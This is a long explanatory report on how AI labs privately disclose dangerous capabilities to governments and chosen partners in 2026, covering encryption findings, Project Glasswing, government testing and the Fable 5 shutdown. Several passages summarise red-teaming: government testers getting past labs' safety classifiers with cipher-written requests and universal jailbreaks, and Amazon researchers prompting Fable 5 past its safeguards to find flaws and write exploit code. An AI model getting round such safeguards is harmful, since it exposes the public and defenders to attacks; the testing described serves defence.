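# Telling governments and chosen insiders about dangerous AI capabilities before the public

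## What private disclosure is and who gets told

Private disclosure in AI is the practice of telling chosen recipients what a model can do without telling the public. Outsiders rarely see it happen, but one recipient mentioned it on X on 2 December 2026. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, whose network carries much of the internet's traffic, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." He added that Cloudflare could not yet give all the details, according to Robinson's *Cloudflare CEO Issues Urgent Warning Over Internet Encryption*.

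The briefing concerned weaknesses that AI models had found in some of the encryption protecting the internet. Earlier that day, the NSA (the National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects US national security systems) and two other federal offices had announced that AI companies had disclosed such discoveries. The offices said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it* (Sabin and Olson, 2026) reports that eight technology companies, after private briefings, then urged everyone to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Banks, hospitals and bitcoin holders learned that day that there was a problem, but had not yet been told what it was.

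### How a lab comes to know

A dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that could cause severe harm if misused, though the same skill is often useful. In April, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to a restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* that, according to the company, the model had already found thousands of unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, the oldest 27 years old. Finding such a flaw can help a defender patch it or an attacker break in. In biology, the fear is that a model could lead a novice through work that used to take years of training. In 2025, Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quoted Anthropic and OpenAI as warning that frontier models were "on the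 cusp" of this.

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, find dangerous capabilities by testing for them. Staff give the model tasks, such as breaking into a test network or attacking a cipher, and compare the results with thresholds that the company has published in its safety framework. Ideally, each threshold is paired with a required level of safeguards. If a model reaches the threshold and the company cannot provide those safeguards, it stops developing or deploying the model until it can.

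In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. They acknowledge that a young field may score low, and they graded written commitments, which may differ from what a company does. Still, no company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds use words like "severe" that can't be measured. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for dangers they had not already listed. A lab therefore has wide discretion over whether it has found anything worth reporting, and it can easily miss a capability that nobody thought to test for.

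A lab can know about a dangerous capability months before release, because a working model still has to go through more tests, safeguards and commercial decisions. In March, an accidentally published draft described Mythos as far ahead of other models in cyber capabilities. The public got a model of that class, Fable 5, on 9 June. The gap was wider for the encryption weaknesses. The labs' private talks with the administration began in the summer, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), and the public warning came in December. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, but they are withholding the exact discovery dates, so outsiders cannot calculate how long they knew.

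Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argued in the Transformer article that the public deserves to hear sooner after a lab notices a capability, so that it has longer to prepare. The obvious objection is that attackers would hear at the same time, though how serious that is depends on what the lab announces.

### The fact, the details and the model

A lab can disclose that a capability exists, share technical details of what the model found, or give access to the model itself. Each does a different kind of damage if it leaks.

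News of a dangerous capability can move markets and start a panic even without technical details. Prince's posts contained no method of attack, but Bitcoin, which authorises payments with elliptic curve cryptography, one of the two kinds of encryption he named, fell from about $59,300 to near $50,900 by the next morning (Torpey, 2026, *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning*). The federal announcement and a week of rumours had already unsettled investors, so the posts cannot account for the whole fall. By 5 December a US official was telling reporters that nobody was emptying bank accounts and that there was no reason to stockpile food. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the difficulty of warning the public without causing panic or helping adversaries.

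Knowing that a hidden discovery exists helps adversaries because it tells them a search will succeed, and small hints narrow that search. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) recounts how Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely respected cryptography library, looked at which algorithms the NSA's public guidance flagged. He inferred that the discovery might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Valsorda may be wrong, but hostile governments can read the same guidance.

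Technical details are closer to instructions for an attack. If the attack exploits a software flaw, it stops working on each machine that installs the patch. A weakness in a cipher's mathematics can't be patched that way, so every organisation that uses the cipher has to replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI, who have known about the problem longer than almost anyone, expect to finish replacing their own ciphers in the first half of 2027. Sabin and Olson note that an algorithm that breaks a cipher becomes a prime target for foreign spies even if the lab reports it responsibly, and VandeHei reports that US intelligence officials feared theft by China. He also reports that the labs have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. A thief would need a great deal of computing power too, so leaked details would presumably help a rich state well before they helped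 an ordinary criminal.

Someone who steals the description of one flaw learns only about that flaw, but someone with access to the model can keep finding new ones in whatever software they choose. A lab can withdraw access, though, which it cannot do with information it has already shared. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend all use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Such an order could not make an executive forget a briefing or disable a stolen copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

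### Who hears, and what they can do

National testing bodies can check whether a lab is right about a model's dangers. Britain has the UK AI Security Institute, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Under agreements reached in May, a CAISI-led group tests unreleased models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Testers can measure a danger, but others have to repair the systems it threatens.

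VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency able to probe top models and handle an encryption emergency. The NSA can warn the owners of classified systems, and the administration can ask a lab to pause a line of research, as it did here. The NSA can also use a weakness against foreign targets, which gives it a motive to keep the weakness secret. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses, a question only people with access to classified information can answer.

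Foreign governments can protect their own networks if they are told about dangerous capabilities. The European Commission confirmed on 1 June that it had agreed with Anthropic on access to Mythos, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). President Trump signed an executive order the next day. It provides for a voluntary preview by the US government before any other "trusted partner", according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI. In *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner.

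Private disclosure is easiest to justify for infrastructure firms, since a cloud provider or browser maker can fix a problem for millions of people who never hear of it. Prince told Nolan (2026), in *This isn't over*, that Cloudflare often learns of security flaws early because so much of the internet runs through its network. If AI did break modern encryption, he said, the results would have to be "very carefully shared with critical parties". Such firms also have products to sell. Cloudflare has offered post-quantum encryption since 2022, and its shares rose 15% on the day after the warning, according to Landymore (2026), in *The CEO of Cloudflare Is "Vagueposting About the End of the Internet*. The rise is not evidence that anyone traded on the briefing, but it suggests how much someone with a day's notice could have gained.

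Paying customers mostly receive access to the model, which they use to search their own systems for flaws. The bank JPMorganChase was among the first companies in Project Glasswing. These customers' main weakness is that they depend on the supplier. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that the June shutdown frustrated companies across the cyber and technology sectors. Investors can't repair flaws, but those told early can buy, sell or put pressure on managers. When news of Mythos got out in March, shares in seven security companies fell by 5% to 11%.

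Legislators need to know early enough to hold hearings, approve funding and change the law. Soghoian says policymakers, the public and most security specialists were left in December to piece the story together from "breadcrumbs". Academic cryptographers were largely silent. As Soghoian understands it, those who know have sworn secrecy and risk losing their access to information if they speak. An embargo is an agreement to keep quiet until a set date or event, and here one covered many of the people best able to explain the news.

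### Fairness, security and accountability

People can judge a private disclosure by its fairness (who gains and who loses when some people know first), its security (whether the secrecy protects more people than it exposes), and its accountability (who can check the people who know).

Disclosure can be fair without telling everyone at once. If Cloudflare hears early and repairs its network, its customers are protected sooner. The complaint that early disclosure is unfair is stronger when only the recipient benefits. For instance, Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller and open-source labs worry that a few dominant firms are shaping federal safety rules that will entrench those firms' own models.

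Whether silence improves security depends heavily on a guess about how close attackers are to the same discovery. Silence does defenders little harm if attackers are years behind, but if attackers are about to catch up, each month of it leaves people who haven't been told exposed to those who already know. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her view supports continuing the research, but it also counts against keeping the results secret for long.

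Accountability looks like the weakest part of the practice in 2026. Forlini (2026), in *Baffling*, reported that the White House chose not to publish its framework for vetting models before release. The benchmark used to decide which models have advanced cyber capabilities is classified. Publishing it could help attackers improve their own systems, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), but without it customers, researchers and policymakers struggle to judge whether officials apply the rules consistently. The companies' commitments are voluntary. In September six of them signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, described by Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*,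 summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves".

The same arrangement can be bad for accountability and good for security. VandeHei likens the NSA's unpublicised scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime". He reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and he cannot say why it keeps this quiet. But he thinks the handling of the encryption findings, where the concern was security, was smart and proactive.

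### The main events of 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March | Fortune reveals that Anthropic is testing Mythos, after a draft text becomes public by accident | Nolan |
| 7 April | Anthropic opens Project Glasswing to selected organisations | Nolan |
| May | Leading US labs agree to let CAISI test models before release | *US to evaluate upcoming models* |
| 1 June | The European Commission confirms an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos | PPC Land |
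| 2 June | President Trump signs an order creating a voluntary federal review up to 30 days before a model's release | PPC Land |
| June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14412, to speed the move to post-quantum cryptography | NSA |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for general use | RUSI |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Just Security |
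| Summer | Private talks begin between frontier labs and the administration about AI progress towards breaking encryption | VandeHei |
| 4 August | The White House reviews its vetting framework with AI companies and keeps the text confidential | Forlini |
| 29 September | AI company leaders meet President Trump at the White House; six companies sign a voluntary safety accord | Basu; Mascellino |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes research on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards | Soghoian |
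| 2 December | The NSA and two other federal offices announce that AI companies have disclosed cryptographic discoveries | NSA |
| 2 December | Eight technology companies urge an immediate change of encryption | Sabin and Olson |
| 3 December | Bitcoin falls to its lowest level since August 2024 | Torpey |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that they separately found weaknesses and reported them to the US government | Anthropic |

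## How labs report dangerous capabilities to governments

In the United States, a frontier lab that finds a dangerous capability mostly decides for itself whether and when to tell the government. Federal officials have no statutory power to make companies hand over their models (De Mooy 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require reports, mainly about accidents and models that are about to go on sale. The labs reported the biggest finding of 2026 voluntarily. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI about their progress on the mathematics behind encryption.

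### Voluntary testing

CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024. MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put fast innovation ahead of guardrails.

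Labs usually give governments access to the model itself. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, the May agreements allow testing before and after release, and developers may supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers want those versions because companies train their public models to refuse dangerous requests. If a public model fails to write an attack, the tester can't tell whether it lacks the skill or is refusing. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* cites an official count of more than 40 evaluations, some on models that companies never released.

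This kind of testing is timed to the lab's releases. A lab about to launch a model has a reason to call CAISI, but one that notices something alarming halfway through training can wait, and the government may not know to ask.

UK AISI also depends on the labs' cooperation. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave UK AISI and CAISI non-public versions of their classifiers, the smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests. The government testers found several ways round them, including requests written in cipher and "universal" jailbreaks, single techniques that unlock a range of forbidden behaviour. The companies then used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. This is good evidence that private access can improve security, since the labs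 could work on the flaws before criminals heard of them.

Neither body can stop a release, and the public cannot easily learn what they found in a particular model. De Mooy writes that the administration reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing reports on its assessments.

### The August 2026 framework

President Trump's order of 2 June, Executive Order 14409, gave officials 60 days to design a more formal process. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* sets out what a lab may do under it:

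- ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model"
- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it
- work with the government to choose those partners

The 30-day period therefore ends at the first private release, and the public may wait longer. An earlier draft had a longer window. The Washington Times (2026) reported industry fears that it would delay products or stop companies sharing models with allied countries that do their own safety testing. The paper named Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the White House adviser David Sacks as opponents, and reported that OpenAI supported the order.

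A model becomes "covered" if it scores above a set threshold on a classified benchmark of hacking skill (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). The NSA director decides which models qualify, in consultation with others (Insurance Journal, *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order*, 2026). Because the threshold is also classified, a lab can't work out in advance whether its model will qualify. It has to ask, which reveals the model's existence to the government. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would apparently fall outside the definition.

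The government promises to protect the lab's intellectual property, guard against insider threats, and limit what officials do with the model and whom they tell. It also keeps its own rules private, although the framework, unlike the benchmark, is not classified. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported in early August that officials would not say who had seen it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and on 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

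On paper, a lab can decline to take part, because the order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one without an existing statute or a new law from Congress. De Mooy worries about labs that do take part, because the public rules don't settle when the 30 days begin, what would justify an extension or what happens when the time runs out. The government's actions in June gave labs some idea of how it might handle these questions.

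### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", and 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Critical safety incidents include a model escaping its developer's control and hurting someone, or deceiving its developer in a way that shows a greatly increased risk of catastrophe. Discovering that a model *could* do great harm is not such an incident, so these deadlines don't cover most of the findings in this report.

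A second duty in SB 53 comes closer to covering dangerous capabilities. Charnock and colleagues note that the largest developers must assess the catastrophic risks of using their models inside the company and send the state a summary every quarter. A lab that had privately found a way to weaken a cipher might have to include it in the summary if it judged the risk catastrophic. But they also point out that California has not specified what the summaries must contain. The state exempts both kinds of report from public-records requests.

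New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, gives large developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so New York has not yet received any reports. Congress could weaken both state laws. In June, the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan discussion draft that would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model passes 10²⁵ training operations. Developers that follow the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, also send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards by the time they put it on the European market. European officials can therefore learn that a powerful model exists well before they learn what is dangerous about it. If a developer never puts a model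 on the European market, it may never send a risk report. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

| Channel | Status in December 2026 | What prompts a report | What the government gets | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Active, voluntary | Usually a planned release | The model, sometimes without safeguards | Which labs take part; few or no test results since June |
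| UK AISI testing | Active, voluntary | Usually a planned release | Models and non-public safeguards | Whatever UK AISI and the labs choose to publish |
| White House framework | Active, voluntary | A model that may pass the classified hacking threshold | Access for up to 30 days before trusted partners | The executive order, but not the framework or the threshold |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A critical safety incident; also every quarter for internal use | Incident reports and summaries of risk assessments | Companies' own safety frameworks and release reports; anonymised state summaries from 2027 |
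| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | A safety incident | An incident report within 72 hours | Companies' own safety frameworks; annual reports from a new state office |
| EU AI Office | In force, with fines since August 2026 | Passing 10²⁵ operations; putting a model on the market | A notification, then a report on risks | At most a summary of the report |

The last column has little in it. Charnock and colleagues think labs could fill it without much danger by giving regulators the sensitive details and the public a redacted summary, sometimes after a short delay. They concede that this can't prevent embarrassment when a company's practices are bad, and companies may mind the embarrassment most.

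### How Fable 5 went offline

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted defenders. They share one underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had notified the government several times about the planned launch and the government had not objected. Three days after the release, the government forced both models offline because of a report from another company.

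Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had been stress-testing Fable. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they found a way to prompt the model past its safeguards, and it identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

Accounts differ on how the finding reached the White House. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), citing two sources familiar with Amazon, describes something close to an accident. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on 11 June during a call about an unrelated subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, adding that he was worried about the hacking skills of every lab's models. In the Axios account, Amazon called officials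 that night to share its report, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. A Politico source cited in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

The people directly involved have said much less in public. Amazon said it was "not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel" on security, but would not give details. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak. Anthropic said only that the government "became aware" of the report. Jassy's call is well reported, but the reports rely on anonymous sources, and it is still unclear whether Amazon volunteered the finding or was answering a request.

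The two sides also disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. Officials say they spent hours that morning asking Anthropic to act. Sacks says they asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A source at Anthropic says the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed shortly after 5 p.m., and the models were offline by 10 p.m.

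The letter required a licence before Anthropic could give any foreign national access, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. It did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so everyone lost access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it confidentially tell a single company that a particular export now needs a licence. The public could read the terms only after Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June.

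According to the essay, the letter may not have been lawful. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil can count as exporting it, but only if the technology is "released" to that person. Fable's users get answers but never see the model's weights or code, and the Commerce Department wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. Commerce could reply that foreign labs can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions. The essay's response is that people can also, with a lot of work, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, and the rules don't treat sharing that version with a foreigner as an export. A lawsuit filed on 23 June makes a similar case against the order.

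It is unclear whether the jailbreak was dangerous. Anthropic tested the same tasks on other models and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the one exploit. Anthropic has an interest in this result, but it named the models, so others can check. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of question that ordinary defenders ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

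Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised it. SC Media reports that the letter, "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", was addressed to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. The signatories argued that the order took the best tools away from defenders while attackers could get similar help elsewhere. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, Stamos explained that Fable could write a "proof of concept", code showing that a flaw is real, which helps a security team as well as a hacker. Only the Mythos models could turn such proofs into complete attacks that ran by themselves. The order also took Mythos 5 away from the vetted defenders, although Amazon's report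 was about Fable.

Officials may have known something they couldn't publish. Nolan relays a Semafor report that the government suspected a China-linked group was already using the jailbreak, though Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic says the White House never raised Chinese access with it. Herrera and Nolan also relay a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, partly because Anthropic kept giving more organisations access to Mythos. These reports make the shutdown easier to understand, but on the public evidence, Amazon's finding was a weak reason to take a product away from all its users.

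The government restored access in stages, approving Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifting the controls on 30 June. Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after it became unavailable. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts harmless coding work more often. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with the urgency of 12 June.

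Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with its own staff working beside the testers. It will quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and show them its intelligence on hackers before publishing it. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage labs across the industry from being open with the government. Anthropic could become more open while other labs become less so, since a lab that has just lost its main product will promise a great deal, and its competitors may decide to keep fewer written records.

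### GPT-5.6 and the NSA's quiet vetting

Two weeks after the Fable order, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 under restrictions that the government had requested in advance. OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on 24 June that the government wanted the model to go first to a short list of trusted partners and would be "approving access customer by customer". The request came out of talks with the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices. Stan describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch beforehand.

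OpenAI complied and opened a limited preview on 26 June. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the president, argues that the treatment of Anthropic made the request an implicit threat, so OpenAI's agreement was voluntary in name only. That seems plausible, though outsiders can't know how OpenAI would have answered in May. The quieter process was clearly better for customers, because most had to wait 12 days for a new product, while Fable's users lost one they already relied on. Early reporting made the quieter process possible, but it also gave officials a say over individual customers that no statute had clearly given them.

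The public heard about both of these cases within days, but there may be others it has not heard about. VandeHei reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, without naming them or saying why they were rejected. Some of them may be Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If he means others, the government has blocked products without telling potential users, in a process that its own executive order describes as voluntary. A rejected lab has little reason to complain in public, because it would have to reveal the capability that worried the NSA and would annoy the officials who will review its next model.

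### Allies wait their turn

In September the US government asked labs to let American agencies test new models before UK AISI does. The industry had worried about something like this in the spring, when the draft order had a longer window, and the final framework has not settled the matter. In October Conner still listed questions that the unpublished text leaves open, including whether labs may share covered models with foreign governments at all.

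There is a reasonable case for putting American agencies first. Each extra group with access to an unreleased model increases the risk of a leak, and because the labs are American, the US government is best placed to make them act if testing turns up something alarming. But if the Americans use their full 30 days and the lab then wants to launch, UK AISI may have only a few days for tests that take weeks, or may have to finish them after release. Labs would also lose a second opinion when it is most useful, since one team alone might have missed some of the weaknesses that government testers found in Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards. And if the NSA rejects a model, British officials may never examine it, even though someone could still steal its weights from the company's servers.

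Events in June had already shown how little say US allies have. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK were using Fable when it went offline. The French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau called the episode a "wake-up call" and argued that a nation relying on others for its technology can be cut off overnight. The EU has a legal right to a report on any powerful model sold in Europe, even if the US government objects. UK AISI, by contrast, relies on the labs' voluntary cooperation, and the labs now have a strong reason to cooperate mostly with the US government.

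### The argument over a secret rulebook

Critics of the August framework object most that only the companies it governs can read it. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of the industry, said that the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks" or see who is shaping the rules. Rocco, in *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who compares AI companies with banks, whose outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, says the complaint has support on the left and the right, and adds that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

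The Center for American Progress argues that, under unpublished rules, a president could secretly let one political party have the newest model before an election and keep it from the other. It offers no evidence that anyone has done this, but its concern is that nobody outside could find out.

A column in Semafor offers the best defence of the secrecy. The columnist concedes that the public would not accept secret tests for medicines or cars, but argues that the White House isn't hiding much, because the science of testing AI is about as mature as aviation was in the 1920s. On this view, nobody can certify a model as safe yet, and the framework's main use is to give the US government early knowledge of coming capabilities. That knowledge could help with both cyberattack and defence, so a government would want to keep it private anyway. The other defence is that publishing a benchmark could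 help attackers.

These defences conflict. If the tests are too crude to show that a model is safe, they are also a weak basis for deciding that it is too dangerous to sell, and an adversary would learn little from reading them. The head start is a better reason for secrecy, but only about what a model can do. It doesn't explain why the government should hide its procedure, such as how long a review may last or how a lab can appeal.

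De Mooy points to a precedent in American export controls, which for decades have used published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key or the speed of a processor, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Companies knew the limits, and foreign spies learned little. Setting thresholds for AI is harder because no single number measures how dangerous a model is. De Mooy lists problems with counting training operations, which a company can keep just below the limit or make irrelevant by improving the model afterwards. A published threshold for hacking skill might have the same weakness, since labs could learn to make their models score just under it. That is a fair reason to keep the benchmark secret, and perhaps the exact threshold, but not to hide how many models the government has reviewed, how long the reviews took and how many models it turned down.

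The Fable case also suggests that outside experts can publicly assess a government's response if they have seen the evidence behind it. Anthropic had shown Moussouris the report that alarmed the government, so she could tell reporters that the government had overreacted. If the NSA has turned down other models, no independent expert has been able to say publicly whether those decisions were right.

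## How the first customers are chosen

Usually the lab that built a model decides who may use it first. US officials had a say in who got early access to GPT-5.6, but Anthropic chose its own partners for Project Glasswing, and many of them were using Mythos before the public knew the programme existed. Being left out mattered more than it does in an ordinary product trial, because those excluded went without the best available tool for finding flaws in their own systems while Anthropic was warning that attackers would soon have something similar.

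### Project Glasswing

Officials and a few customers already knew about Mythos when a mistake revealed it to the public. A draft that disclosed the model had been left in a data store that anyone could search. On 26 March *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the store also held details of an invitation-only retreat for chief executives. Anthropic then confirmed to Fortune (2026) that "early access customers" were already testing the model. Three days later Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the company was privately warning top US officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. On 10 April Fortune (2026) dated those warnings to at least a month earlier.

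Anthropic's launch announcement of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven outside partners. Seven were large technology companies (Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom) and two were security firms, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The others were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. Anthropic had also given access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

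Partners were to use Mythos for defence and, as far as they could, share what they learned with each other. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. It also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations.

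Anthropic did not publish criteria that companies could use to apply. It described the partners' systems as a very large part of the world's shared "attack surface", the software that attackers can reach. It told open-source maintainers how to apply, but not other organisations. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent the next two months lobbying Anthropic behind the scenes.

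Anthropic gave the clearest statement of the selection test on 2 June, when it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got access, presumably because anyone who broke into a partner's network might be able to use the model. Anthropic did not list the requirements in the announcement.

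Reach is a sensible criterion, but this test is loose. Anthropic makes the estimates itself and has not published them for individual partners. It also has not defined "affect", which could cover harms as different as a stolen email address and a week without electricity. Since the figure applies only to "most" partners, Anthropic must have chosen some on other grounds.

### Who was in and who was out

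All eleven organisations that Anthropic named in April have their headquarters in the United States. The list included no hospital, water company or government body. Anthropic has since named a few more organisations, describing work by Cloudflare, Mozilla and Oracle in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), published on 22 May.

Surprisingly, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency that helps banks, power plants and other essential services defend themselves, did not have Mythos, although some other government agencies were using it, Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported on 21 April. A week earlier, Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) had pointed out that water systems and gas suppliers, which struggle to update their technology, stood to gain a great deal from the model.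 The government normally brings such utilities together with the big technology suppliers, but it was fighting with Anthropic and had spent a year cutting CISA's resources.

The June expansion filled some of these gaps. Anthropic said the new group covered power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and included many vendors whose code other organisations rely on. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had also received access.

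Anthropic did not name the new members in its announcement, so a hospital still couldn't look up whether the maker of its patient-records software had checked it with Mythos. Partners had reason to want their names withheld, because a public list of organisations busy finding holes in their own systems would interest attackers. But outsiders also can't check Anthropic's choices against its criterion, except in the handful of cases where a member's name is public.

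Anthropic's published list included its competitor Google but not OpenAI. The independent developer Simon Willison wrote at the launch that it would be great to see OpenAI involved, since its GPT-5.4 already had a strong reputation for finding flaws. OpenAI was instead running its own programme, which included some firms missing from Anthropic's list.

### The confidentiality clause

For about the first five weeks, members of Glasswing could not freely warn people outside it. Quartz (2026) reported that the original policy required partners to keep their findings inside the programme.

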